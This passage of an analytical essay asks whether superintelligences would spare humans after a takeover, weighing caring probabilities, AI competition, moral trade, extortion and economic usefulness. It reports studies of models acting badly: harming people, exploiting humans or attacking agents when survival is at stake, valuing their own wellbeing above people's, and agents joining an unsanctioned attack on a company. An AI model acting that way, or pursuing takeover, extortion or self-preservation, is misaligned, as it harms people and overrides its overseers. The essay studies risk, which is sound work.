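| 1% | 10% | almost certain | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 63% | 0.1% |
| 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

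A thousand independent attempts would probably produce at least one superintelligence that cares about humans, even if each had only a one in a thousand chance of success. So Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on either a far smaller chance per attempt or correlated failures. The reason they give suggests the latter. They say that caring about people has a complicated structure and that nobody is close to knowing how to connect it to an AI's drives. If so, every developer lacks the same knowledge, and their systems will fail for the same reason.

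Some evidence suggests that present AI systems have quite similar preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) inferred the preferences of 23 language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, from their choices between pairs of outcomes. The more capable the models were, the more similar their preferences were, even across model families. The researchers suspect this is because developers train them on much of the same text.

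*The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) compares frontier models with people on ten dilemmas that set one value against another, such as honesty against equity. On seven of them, most models sided with the human majority. Human majorities ranged from 52 to 74 per cent, whereas 87 to 99 per cent of the models' answers fell on the same side. A value that a minority of people hold could therefore be almost absent from even a large population of AI systems. The argument that at least one superintelligence would care about humans relies on such a minority being present.

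Copies of a single model have even more in common. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an unsanctioned attack on the AI-hosting company Hugging Face. Copies don't all behave identically, then, but large numbers of them can go wrong together, so a thousand copies of a model should count as far fewer than a thousand separate chances. If the number of chances is closer to the number of leading developers, say five, then a p of 10 per cent gives a 41 per cent chance that at least one would care if the five are independent, and a lower chance if they tend to turn out alike.

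### The inference from humans

Christiano estimates p from humans, the only case anyone has observed. Humans evolved without anyone trying to make them kind, yet he estimates that they are more than a million times kinder to weaker creatures than an AI would need to be to spare humanity. He finds it strange to be confident that AI systems will be that much less kind than humans.

Soares summarised the reasoning back to him with numbers. Having seen this kind of concern arise once, one might start at about 50 per cent that it will arise again. Arguments about the peculiarities of human history might lower that to 10 per cent, but they shouldn't lower it to 0.1 per cent, especially when the concern can be so weak. Laplace's rule of succession, a textbook rule for learning from very few trials, gives a higher starting point. After one success in one trial, the chance of success on the next is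 (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or two thirds. Both starting points assume that evolution and AI training are similar enough for one to be informative about the other.

Christiano thinks human kindness is fair evidence about whether an AI would spare its makers, despite the worry that humans have picked out one of their own quirks and assumed that other minds will share it. Any species that builds a powerful AI has reason to ask whether the AI will spare it, whether or not the species is kind. He accepts that the same inference would be a mistake with art, since people would only think to ask whether AI systems will like art because they like it themselves.

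He also applies a version of the at-least-one argument to a single mind. If a superintelligence's preferences are a jumble of many separate parts, only a tiny fraction of them has to concern existing weak creatures, and the more independent the parts are, the more chances there are that one of them will. This would help even if there were only one superintelligence. But correlation is a problem here too, because a single training process produces all the parts.

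Soares replies that the details of human concern for others are contingent, and that AI systems will probably end up with different ones. Christiano recounts Yudkowsky's list of such contingencies: humans had to trade favours, weren't clever enough to keep exact accounts of kinship and debts, lived mostly among allies, used empathy to predict each other, and came to believe in religions and in objective morality. Christiano understands Yudkowsky to give alien species perhaps a 5 per cent chance of being nice and AI systems roughly no chance.

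Christiano thinks the list supports his side. If many unrelated things each made humans a little kinder, then some other mixture of causes would probably make aliens or AI systems kinder too. This depends on how the causes combine. Suppose there are ten, and an AI has an independent, even chance of having a counterpart to each. The chance that it cares slightly is 99.9 per cent if any one cause is enough, but about 0.1 per cent if all ten are needed, and the argument from humans was supposed to rule out a figure that low. Christiano sees no sign that kindness needs a special combination, which is more plausible the weaker the kindness is. But his argument is more persuasive for slight concern in general than for concern in a form people could live with, which might well need several things to go right at once.

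AI training has some advantages over evolution as a source of kindness. Developers train models to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and being kind to humans is usually a good way for a model to get rewards. The objection Christiano found most compelling is that evolution shaped humans while they were fairly stupid. If it had kept selecting them as they became clever enough to see exactly when kindness was wasteful, it might eventually have removed their kindness. Developers, by contrast, keep training AI systems as they get smarter. He thinks this would matter only if kindness were a disadvantage in training, which is possible for agents that developers reward mainly for finishing tasks.

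The two men disagree less than they seem to. Soares wasn't sure he would put more than 90 per cent on AI systems simply leaving everyone dead. He thinks much of the remaining probability could be outcomes in which an AI keeps people alive but warps them, so his probability that an AI would care about humans in a way that keeps them safe would be lower than 10 per cent.

### Whether competition would wear caring away

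Even if early AI systems cared slightly about humans, their successors might not. One contributor to the debate expects an explosion of AI systems that build further AI systems and vary in how much they care about humans and how quickly they seize resources. Those that seized more resources and left more successors like themselves would become more common. After many generations, the surviving values would be the ones that had best helped systems spread in the early rush. Concern for humans is unlikely to be among them, and a very slight concern would be especially easy to lose. It would survive only if some early systems cared and AI systems as a group learned to coordinate before too many generations had passed.

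How quickly competition removes slight caring depends on how much growth a caring system gives up. Suppose it grows by a fraction c less than an indifferent rival in each generation. After g generations, its resources relative to the rival's have shrunk by a factor of about

$$e^{-cg}.$$

If c is a billionth, that ratio takes about 700 million generations to halve. Selection this weak hardly matters, which fits Christiano's view that there is almost no pressure against tiny amounts of kindness. But sparing humans takes far more than a billionth of the resources available just after a takeover. If several superintelligences shared Earth, a caring one that waited for people to reach shelter would quickly fall behind its rivals.

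A patient system could avoid this loss, and so preserve its concern for humans, by competing as hard as everyone else and acting on that concern only after the race is over. But all the humans might be dead by then.

Selection that is too weak to remove a superintelligence's concern for humans is also too weak to restore that concern after an accidental loss. If each redesign has a 1 per cent chance of dropping it, only 37 per cent of lineages still have it after a hundred redesigns. The systems might try to prevent this. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more opposed to futures in which their own preferences reversed. A superintelligence with the same preference would try to build successors that share its values, and would then face the same kind of problem its makers faced when they built it.

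The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that competition is so destructive. In a talk in December 2025, he pointed out that plankton compete ferociously in a fairly uniform ocean, and that this has produced enormous diversity instead of one super-plankton that displaced all the others. Human values came out of the same sort of competition. Groups whose members cooperate beat individuals who don't, and he thinks affection, anger at cheats, and ideas like honour and justice exist largely because they hold such groups together. In his view, competing AI systems might well develop similar values.

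Millidge's argument requires that the agents have roughly equal power, something to gain from cooperating, a way to prevent cheating, and a memory of who did what. They also can't be so clever that they simply calculate the best moment to betray each other. He isn't sure that AI systems would meet these conditions, since they might merge with one another or read each other's minds, which would make some of our values pointless.

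Humans would fail the condition about power. Commenters on the talk saw no reason why the trust and affection that develop among machines should extend to people. One compared such a society to a world of corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements, but which nobody values for their own sake. This objection seems right. Competition could preserve recognisable values among superintelligences without helping humans, because it rewards kindness towards those who can return it or retaliate. People could do neither, so they would depend on that kindness extending to them anyway, as some human kindness extends to animals.

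### How present models weigh human lives

Current language models provide the only direct evidence of how AI systems treat human interests. Mazeika and colleagues collected 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They also swapped the order of the options, because models sometimes favour whichever comes first.

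From these choices they estimated how much each model valued each outcome. Their method gives an outcome x an average value μ and a spread σ, so that the model's preferences can be a bit inconsistent, and the chance that it prefers x to y is

$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where Φ turns the gap between the averages into a probability using the normal distribution. For things that come in quantities, such as lives, they fitted a logarithmic curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, and worked out how many of one thing the model treated as equal to another.

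OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of some other AIs above that of certain humans. Taken literally, the logarithmic curve implies that a fall from eight billion living people to four billion is exactly as bad as a fall from two people to one. That extrapolates too far beyond the questions behind the curve to be reliable, but it is a reason not to assume that a model's concern grows in proportion to the number of lives.

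Critics objected that asking models which state of the world is preferable might have led them to consider what else each answer implies, such as how good a country's hospitals are, instead of comparing lives. One critic reworded the question and found that GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker. A researcher who worked on the study said that letting models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one.

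In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether the results depend on the model's task when it chooses. They gave five models choices between pairs drawn from 50 outcomes, either as standalone questions or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ranking of different kinds of outcome stayed stable, but the exchange rates typically shifted by a factor of 2.47. The least stable choices included those about harm and self-preservation, which matter most here.

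That is a serious problem for estimating the value GPT-4o assigns to a life, but it matters less for the low-cost argument, which depends only on whether humans get more than about a billionth of the weight. Changing the estimate by a factor of two or three would rarely move it across that threshold.

The evidence on how models treat their own interests is patchier. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) offered models trade-offs involving shutdown, deletion, reduced computing power and leisure time. Only 5 of the 48 combinations tested showed a coherent preference, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) put 11 models in a simulated struggle for survival, where they could share resources, cooperate, or take a forbidden resource that humans critically needed. Some behaved ethically, some exploited the humans, and others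 changed their behavior with the circumstances. Many behaved worse when resources were scarce, as they would be for AI systems just after a takeover.

The framing of a scenario can affect a model's behaviour as much as scarcity does. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a simulation in which GPT-4o attacked another AI agent in 83.3 per cent of trials when survival was at stake, but in only 16.7 per cent when the scenario was a game. The paper presents the difference as a sign of genuine survival instincts, but it could equally mean that the model recognised a kind of story and continued it.

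A model can also recognise harm without avoiding it. *ManagerBench* (2025) puts models in charge of business decisions where the most effective choice would hurt someone. Many consistently chose the harmful option, even though they agreed with humans about how harmful it was. A control version, in which only objects would be harmed, showed that some of the models that avoided hurting people were simply overcautious.

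Something similar happens with creatures weaker than humans. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) measures how often AI agents choose options that don't harm animals when a harmful one best fits the user's request. Random choice would avoid harm about 65 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 matched that rate, and the other nine models fell below it, with GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 lowest at 19 per cent. Nothing suggests that these models dislike animals. The harm was a side effect of pursuing the task, which is also how most writers expect industrial expansion to kill people.

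None of this shows that such models care less than a billionth as much about humans or animals as about their tasks. In the tests, avoiding a substantial harm means giving up a substantial gain, so a system that cared slightly would usually make the same choice as one that didn't care at all. Good results would also be hard to interpret, because developers train models to give answers that people approve of. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *What if there are lots of different AIs?* that it isn't enough for young AIs to assure us that they care, and that flourishing people would have to remain the best way to satisfy whatever the AIs or their descendants end up pursuing. Tests of present models can't establish this about a future superintelligence, whose training may be quite different.

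It would be more useful to test whether behaviour changes as the sacrifice gets smaller. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) ran a similar test, but the beneficiaries were other AI systems instead of humans. They put five models in seven working environments and recorded whether each one helped or protected another model. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most regard overall, and it showed more when helping meant giving up less, which is the pattern the low-cost argument relies on.

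In one environment, the model had complete power over its subjects because its job was to design experiments on them that might be distressing. In 29 per cent of experiments with impossible tasks, Claude gave the subjects a way to leave, although nobody had asked it to. GPT-5.5 did so in 18 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2 per cent. This variation between developers' models is mildly good news for the hope that at least one system will care. Cassel and colleagues stress that they measured only apparent regard, and that a model might add such protections out of a general aversion to anything resembling harm.

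Two other results are less encouraging. Claude offered comfort more readily than practical help, but humans would need practical help after a takeover. Claude and Gemini also treated models from their own family better than models from other families. If superintelligences favour similar minds, they could care strongly about each other and very little about humans.

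## Moral trade: buying protection from other superintelligences

Suppose that several superintelligences share Earth after a takeover and only one of them cares about humans. Its own restraint wouldn't save anyone, and a war to stop the others might kill the people it was trying to protect, but it could offer its rivals resources in exchange for leaving humans alive. If the others would lose only a billionth of what they could ever own by agreeing, even a caring superintelligence with fairly few resources might be able to compensate them several times over.

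### A price that suits everyone

People can make deals like this when they disagree about what matters. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants fewer animals to suffer. Paul gives a tenth of his income to the world's poor, doesn't think animals matter morally, and eats meat because it is slightly more convenient. Victoria agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty if Paul gives up meat. Neither persuades the other to change their moral views, but both gain from the deal. Paul thinks several hundred dollars a year for the poor is well worth the inconvenience, and Victoria roughly doubles her impact on animal suffering.

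Ord calls this moral trade, meaning trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. Pelc (2025) argues in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* that well-structured moral trades could let both sides gain even in the contest between Democrats and Republicans. Only one party needs a moral reason to trade. Victoria, for example, could pay strangers to stop eating meat. In a deal to protect humanity, the superintelligence that cares about humans would have the moral reason, and the indifferent ones would want only what they received in return.

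The argument that such a deal would save us has four steps:

1. Sparing humanity loses the superintelligences, taken together, only a tiny fraction of the resources they could eventually reach.
2. The caring superintelligence would give up more than that to keep humans alive.
3. So there is a payment that leaves the indifferent superintelligences better off than if they had let everyone die, and that the caring one would rather make than lose the humans.
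4. Superintelligences would find such a deal and keep to it.

The first three steps come down to one inequality. Let s be the caring superintelligence's share of all resources, w the fraction of its own resources that it would pay, and c the cost of sparing humanity as a fraction of the total. A deal is possible if

$$w \times s > c .$$

If a caring superintelligence holds 1 per cent of all resources and would give up a millionth of its share, it can offer 10⁻⁸ of the total, ten times the billionth that preserving the whole Earth might take. If it would give up only a billionth of its share, it can offer 10⁻¹¹ of the total. That is easily enough to keep humans as uploads, which takes about 10⁻¹², but far too little to preserve Earth, and it would secure a delay of only about twenty days for people to get into shelters.

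At these fractions, the caring superintelligence would own 200 million of the roughly 20 billion galaxies that Ord counts as reachable. In the more generous case, it would trade away as many as 200 of them, and buying the whole Earth would take 20. The table shows the smallest fraction of its resources that it would have to be willing to trade, depending on how much it owns.

| Share the caring superintelligence holds | To keep uploads | To buy a month's delay | To preserve Earth |
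|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 6.5 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| 1% | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 650 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.01% | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 6.5 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.0001% | 1 in a million | 1 in 65,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Even a very small player could therefore afford the price if it cared more than slightly. Several carers could also split it, and Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes how parties who each care a little can all gain by agreeing to pay together. (Forethought is a research group that studies how to make the long-term future go well.)

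William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), compare this sort of trade to a multimillionaire trying to collect every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He might buy most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because the other collectors would rather have his money. Trade works best when the parties want different things, as when one group cares about our own solar system and another is just as happy with a distant galaxy. It works badly when both parties want as much as possible of everything and would each use it in their own very particular way. A caring superintelligence that wants one planet left alone would therefore be in a nearly ideal position to trade with others that want matter in general.

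A superintelligence that cares about humans would also have good reason to prefer trade to war. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines deep ecologists and animal welfarists racing to control the future, each with an even chance of winning. Fighting gives each side an expected 50 points out of 100, but a compromise that protects what each cares about most could give each 60. The gain is much bigger for a side that wants something small. If a caring superintelligence with a 1 per cent chance of winning a war chose to fight, humans would have about a 1 per cent chance of survival. If it traded for their safety instead, they might be almost certain to survive, and it would keep nearly everything it started with.

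The caring superintelligence has to compensate the others for what they think they lose by sparing humanity. If they discount the future at 5 per cent a year, they count a month's delay as a loss of about 0.4 per cent. A caring superintelligence with a 1 per cent share would then have to give up 40 per cent of its resources to compensate them for that month. Almost anyone would say that a superintelligence willing to give up that much cares more than slightly about humans.

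### Having something to pay with

Nothing so far explains why the other superintelligences would let the caring one keep its 1 per cent. Tomasik points out that compromises reflect power, regardless of what people think is fair. Following the political scientist James Fearon, he suggests that each side's share should roughly match its chance of winning a fight. A caring superintelligence that the others could easily defeat would have little to trade, even if it were running many factories.

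The other superintelligences would lose very little from a delay, which makes it easy for them to spare humans but also weakens the caring superintelligence's bargaining position. Suppose the most the caring superintelligence could do in a war is delay the others for a month before it lost. They would lose about one part in 65 billion of the reachable universe in that month, so they would rather fight than concede more than that. Even if it used its entire concession to protect humans, it could get only a month's pause. To keep a share worth having, it would need some chance of winning or the ability to do lasting damage.

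Some superintelligences might not want to share at all. Tomasik considers an agent for whom twice the matter is worth four times as much. If M is all the matter there is, a guaranteed half is worth (M/2)², or M²/4, while an even chance of getting everything is worth M²/2, so this agent would rather fight at even odds than split the matter equally. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare, but one with enough power could prevent a peaceful division of resources.

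Timing matters as well. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a race in which the first powerful AI tries to disable the second before it can defend itself. The first one succeeds if

$$\text{attack time} < \text{lag} + \text{defence time},$$

where the lag is how far the second AI is behind. If the second AI is about 60 days behind, an attack takes about 6 days to prepare and a defence about 3, the first AI is almost certain to end up alone. If the lag is 15 days and an attack takes 30, the chance of that falls to about 0.3 per cent. A caring superintelligence that arrived two months late would probably not get to bargain with anyone.

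The caring superintelligence would also have to make the deal while humans were still alive. Many people could die in the takeover, and heat from the factories could kill the rest within a year or so. After that, the caring superintelligence could at most trade for the revival of people whose brains the other superintelligences had happened to scan.

### Who owns Earth

The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining is easy and costs nothing, the parties will reach an efficient arrangement no matter who holds the rights at the start. If the caring superintelligence owned Earth, it would turn down any offer smaller than w × s, and if the indifferent ones owned it, the caring one would buy it for a price above c. Earth survives in both cases if w × s is greater than c.

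Ownership makes a large difference if bargaining fails. If the caring superintelligence owns Earth and the others respect that, humans live when the talks break down. If nobody owns Earth, the factories keep growing and everyone probably dies, for the reasons Soares gives in *But why would the AI kill us?*

Because nobody owns the Earth, the caring superintelligence would also have to make a deal with many others. Suppose there are 99 indifferent superintelligences, each with 1 per cent of the factories. If 98 of them agreed to move into space and the last one refused, its factories alone would overheat the planet only about seven months later than all 99 would have together. Each of the 99 could therefore block the deal. By agreeing, each would lose about a fifth of a galaxy, or about 20 galaxies in total. But if each demanded three galaxies, the total would be 297, more than the 200 that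 the caring superintelligence would give, and all humans would die.

The superintelligences might vote instead. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention majority rule as one way to lose the benefits of trade, because a majority can ban something it barely cares about even if a minority values it enormously. An indifferent majority could assign Earth to industry without considering what others would trade to keep it. The caring superintelligence might still trade for votes, as a small party does when it supports a government's bills in return for the one policy it cares about. Voting would at least remove the vetoes, so the caring superintelligence would have to win over only half of the others, but the losers would have to obey the result.

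### Promises that last

The caring superintelligence would have no galaxies to hand over when the deal is made. The others would give up early growth immediately in exchange for territory that no probe could reach for millions of years. The caring superintelligence gives up little only if it can compensate the others with resources from the far future, so the deal depends on promises that hold for a very long time.

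Ord says moral trade requires two kinds of trust. Factual trust means believing that the other party is doing what it promised, which is difficult when Victoria can't watch all of Paul's meals. Counterfactual trust means believing that the other party wouldn't have done it anyway, since Paul might have been about to give up meat for his health. Friends can ask each other, and strangers could put money into escrow and forfeit it if they broke the deal. Ord also notes that if nobody can enforce a deal and reputation doesn't matter, then under most forms of consequentialism (the view that only outcomes matter) a trader should break it once that is useful. A superintelligence that cares only about how much of the universe it ends up with would also break the deal in that situation.

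AI systems may be able to get around this in ways that people can't. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in the supplement to their book that AIs could inspect each other's minds to see whether a promise is sincere, or redesign themselves so that others can easily tell they are trustworthy. Two AIs could also jointly supervise the construction of a third that represents both their interests. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly expect that superintelligence could make "iron-clad contracts" possible.

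Consensus-1, the AI that kills everyone in the "race" ending of AI 2027, was built to enforce a treaty in this way. The scenario shows how AI systems could keep all their promises to each other while humans gain nothing, because no party insisted on human survival.

Mind inspection is less useful when the two minds are unequal. A much more capable superintelligence might be able to build a mind that passes every honesty test a weaker one can think of, or hide something in the design of their joint successor. A mind that opens itself to inspection also reveals its weaknesses, which is dangerous if the inspector might prefer to attack. If the caring superintelligence held 1 per cent of the resources, it would often be the weaker party.

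Having the indifferent superintelligences spare humans first and collect the galaxies later could help, because they would then be the ones who had to trust a promise. If they were stronger than the caring superintelligence, they could inspect its mind to see whether it meant to keep that promise. The caring superintelligence would need to check only that people were still alive and free. It could station its own machines on Earth to monitor this, or buy the planet and look after it itself, so that the others would only have to stay away and limit their heat. Without either arrangement, the others would have an incentive to provide the minimum that passed as human survival, or to fake it.

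But once the seller has received the last payment, it has no further reason to keep the deal. The caring superintelligence would have to keep paying indefinitely, or use the time it had bought to make Earth defensible. By then the seller would have little incentive to break the deal, because its loss from sparing humans comes mostly from the early delay. Once its factories had moved into space, Earth's sunlight would add almost nothing to their energy supply, so even a small continuing payment would be worth more.

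Tomasik thinks the easiest time to divide the universe is before the first probes leave. Each faction could take a region, or they could all send identical probes carrying an agreed mixture of their goals, which would stop any faction from colonising more than its share. He worries that even this might not last, since it looks very difficult for minds that learn and change to keep the same goals for billions of years. Policing distant regions would also be hard, because a faction could destroy the others' inspectors. He suggests placing a balanced mix of factions in every galaxy so that each can keep the rest in check. If one faction gained total control, nobody could make it honour the agreement, and people would again depend on what it wanted.

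### Humans as hostages

A caring superintelligence that offers to trade resources for human lives also reveals that others could extort it by threatening humans. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't care about them. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

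In the same way, the indifferent superintelligences have little reason to ask for only as much as they would lose by sparing humans. In the example, they would lose 20 galaxies, but the caring superintelligence would give up to 200. If the two sides split the gain evenly, as a standard model called the Nash bargaining solution predicts here, the indifferent side would get 110. If it could credibly refuse any compromise, it would get nearly 200. If the caring superintelligence wanted only to keep people as uploads, the indifferent side would lose about a fiftieth of a galaxy and could still ask for 200, or 10,000 times as much.

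The more the superintelligence cares about humans, the more a hard bargainer could demand in exchange for their safety. If it would give up a tenth of everything it owned to save humanity, the bargainer could demand 20 million galaxies, a million times what preserving Earth would take. Humanity would survive, but the caring superintelligence would have 20 million fewer galaxies to use for everything else it valued.

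If humans would die by default, demanding something in return for sparing them is still only aggressive selling. Threats in the strict sense become possible once the other superintelligences gain nothing by harming people. If the factories are in space and Earth is otherwise safe, any superintelligence with a weapon that can reach Earth could demand galaxies for not using it, then demand more after receiving them. It could also threaten to torture people, which might get more out of the caring superintelligence than a threat to kill them. Humans could end up worse off than if no superintelligence had cared about them, because then none would have had a reason to keep them alive and suffering.

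The usual reply is that a superintelligence would refuse any demand backed by a threat. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi 2024) credits Soares with a version of this idea, that a smart AI wouldn't give in to threats from humans. The same policy could protect a caring superintelligence from its rivals, since nobody gains by threatening it if everyone knows it never gives in.

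How well this works depends on how sure the rivals are. Suppose a threatener demands D, believes the victim will pay with probability q, and loses k by carrying out the threat after a refusal. The threat is worth making if

$$qD-(1-q)k>0, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad q>\frac{k}{D+k}.$$

Let D be 200 galaxies of 100 billion stars each, and suppose that carrying out the threat uses up the resources of a star. The threatener then expects a net gain if it thinks the chance of payment is above about 1 in 20 trillion. A reputation for toughness won't lower its estimate that far. The caring superintelligence would need to prove that it would refuse to pay, perhaps by letting rivals read its mind, and a weaker party may have good reasons not to allow that.

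The superintelligence that cares about humans would also have to commit to refusing payment before its rivals committed to their threats. If another superintelligence had already built a device that would kill everyone unless it received payment, and had made the device impossible to switch off, a later vow not to pay would only ensure that people died. Each side therefore has an incentive to commit first. If both do so without knowing about the other's commitment, the threat goes ahead.

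Even if the caring superintelligence proves that it will never give in to threats, that may not be enough to protect humans. The threatener would gain nothing from the caring superintelligence, but killing the humans could persuade some of the 98 other superintelligences to give in when they are threatened. The loss of a single star would be small compared with that gain.

### Telling a sale from a threat

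A superintelligence that refused every demand connected with human lives would also refuse honest deals that could protect us, so it needs a rule that allows purchases but rules out ransom. The natural test is what the other superintelligence would have done if nobody cared about humans. If it would have covered Earth with factories anyway, it is selling something when it agrees to stop, but if it would have left Earth alone and threatens it only because someone will pay, it is demanding ransom.

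A sensible policy might be to offer the seller only slightly more than it would actually lose by sparing humans. In the example, the caring superintelligence would offer 21 galaxies and refuse to negotiate over 200. An indifferent seller that believed this refusal would accept, because 21 galaxies are better than the 20 it would gain by letting humans die.

Superintelligences with different plans would lose different amounts by sparing humanity, and only the seller may know its real loss, so a buyer might have to guess. If the caring superintelligence guesses too low, honest sellers turn down its offer and everyone dies. If it guesses too high, its offer attracts sellers that never needed Earth. This is Ord's problem of counterfactual trust.

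Sellers could also change their circumstances or goals in order to be paid. Ord recognises that moral trade may encourage bad behaviour. For instance, someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. A superintelligence could likewise put its most important factories on Earth so that moving them really would take a lot of resources, or rewrite its own goals so that it sincerely wanted humans gone. Inspecting its mind would then confirm that its reluctance was genuine. The caring superintelligence would therefore have to examine how the seller came to have its plans, as well as the plans themselves.

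Ord isn't very worried about such incentives. He argues that if people strongly believed that offering moral trades in some area made things worse overall, they would stop offering them. That is reasonable for a vegetarian, who can withdraw her offer and leave the animals no worse off than before. It is less reassuring for the caring superintelligence, because if it stops making offers, the factories keep growing and humans die. Others would also still know that it cares about humans, which is all they need to threaten it.

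The caring superintelligence might be able to direct threats away from humans. Tobias Baumann has proposed surrogate goals, which are harmless things that an agent deliberately comes to care about so that threateners will target them instead. For example, the superintelligence could make itself hate the production of some useless kind of metal sphere as much as it hates human deaths. A rival would then find it easier to threaten to make spheres than to threaten people, and nobody would be hurt if it carried out the threat. This would save lives only if rivals believed the new aversion was as strong as the old one, and it would not reduce the ransom.

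A general rule against threats would be better, and the indifferent superintelligences might have their own reasons to want one. Almost anything with goals has something an enemy can damage. For example, a rival could extort a superintelligence that wants to fill galaxies with paperclips by threatening to melt them down. If enough superintelligences agreed to punish anyone who made threats, humans would benefit too, even though the rule wasn't designed for them.

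MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't confident that everyone would accept such a law or that it would last. Some superintelligences would be much more able to make threats than vulnerable to them, so they would lose by signing. MacAskill and Moorhouse also admit that they haven't studied threats closely, and that little has been published about them, partly because people fear that spreading the ideas could make threats more likely. They think preventing threats is worth a considerable sacrifice, since on many moral views the harm from a few threats that are carried out could outweigh the benefits of a great deal of peaceful trade.

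## Whether humans would be economically worth keeping

Indifferent superintelligences would have their own reason to keep people alive if they benefited economically from doing so. A caring superintelligence that shared Earth with them would then have to give up less to protect humanity, or perhaps nothing. Some writers expect even an indifferent superintelligence to find people useful, because people can work and trade.

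### Trade with someone worse at everything

This hope usually rests on comparative advantage, a principle that economists credit to David Ricardo. It holds that a country gains from trade even with a neighbour that is worse at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 Sylvanian hotdogs, it works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

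Both gain because they give up different numbers of buns to make a hotdog. Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make one hotdog, while Sylvania could make only 1.5. Any exchange rate between those two numbers benefits both, and here they trade at two buns per hotdog. Both would still gain if Freedonia were a million times faster at making both foods.

Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic but points out that it assumes everyone stays alive. Trade saves Freedonia one hour of work. If Freedonia could instead remove the Sylvanians and settle its own workers in Sylvania, fed on the same food, it would gain 50 hours of labour, all more productive than the Sylvanians' had been. Yudkowsky adds that when Europeans reached a new continent, the inhabitants' labour wasn't necessarily worth more to them than the land.

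Suppose a person uses 100 units of inputs a year, such as food, land and energy, and produces 120 units of output. If nobody else can use those inputs, a superintelligence can gain up to 20 units by trading with this person, and it gains nothing by killing them. But if machines could turn the same inputs into 10,000 units, it would lose 9,880 units a year by leaving the inputs with the person. A superintelligence that had to live alongside humans would still trade with them, but it would prefer to use machines instead if it had a choice.

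People could starve even if the superintelligence never took anything by force. Machine owners would pay up to 10,000 units for inputs that a worker can turn into only 120, so workers could no longer afford food and land. Landowners could do very well by feeding themselves from part of their land and renting out the rest, but anyone who lived on wages would need charity. Landowners would also have to hold on to their property, which a superintelligence might talk them out of through a series of legal deals.

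### Horses and ants

Working horses lost their place in the economy in much this way, without anyone needing to dislike them. Britain had 3.25 million of them at the peak in 1901 and under two million by 1924, according to the economic historian Gregory Clark. He points out that there was always some wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but that wage no longer paid for the horse's feed, let alone for breeding a replacement.

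Pessimists also often say that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace, known for surveying AI researchers about the future, thinks this is a poor comparison because ants could do a lot for us, such as cleaning pipes, chasing pests off crops or looking for leaks inside walls. She estimates that a colony of a million eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, so someone could hire it for about $5 of sugar a day. Judging by how fast meat ants strip a carcass, such a colony could clear the crumbs from a small cafeteria's floor every day. A human cleaner charges about $35 an hour. She thinks we don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay. AI systems can talk to us, so they wouldn't face this obstacle.

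Grace seems right that we don't hire ants today because we can't communicate with them, but trade has other requirements. One of her readers added that the ants would have to keep their promises and do some useful task reliably, and that humans would have to lack a cheaper way of getting it done. Humans trading with a superintelligence would probably fail the last condition, because it would have cheaper ways to do what we do. Grace accepts that ants can do many things we can't, whereas AI systems may eventually be able to do everything we can. She doubts that AI systems will reach that point as soon as they become very powerful, so people might keep some niche uses for a while.

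Humans can communicate a little with dogs and bees, but how we treat them doesn't suggest that better communication leads to fair trade. People bred wolves until they had an animal that obeyed. Beekeepers take the honey, replace it with corn syrup and kill uncooperative queens. A superintelligence that found humans useful but difficult could likewise redesign them.

Some of Grace's readers thought a superintelligence might pay people to get out of its way, just as a homeowner might give talking ants $1 to leave instead of spending $20 on poison. But ants that believed the homeowner would use the poison might leave without payment. The offer also makes sense only if killing people takes extra effort, and it would take none if they died because factories overheated the planet.

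### Zinc, theft and taxes

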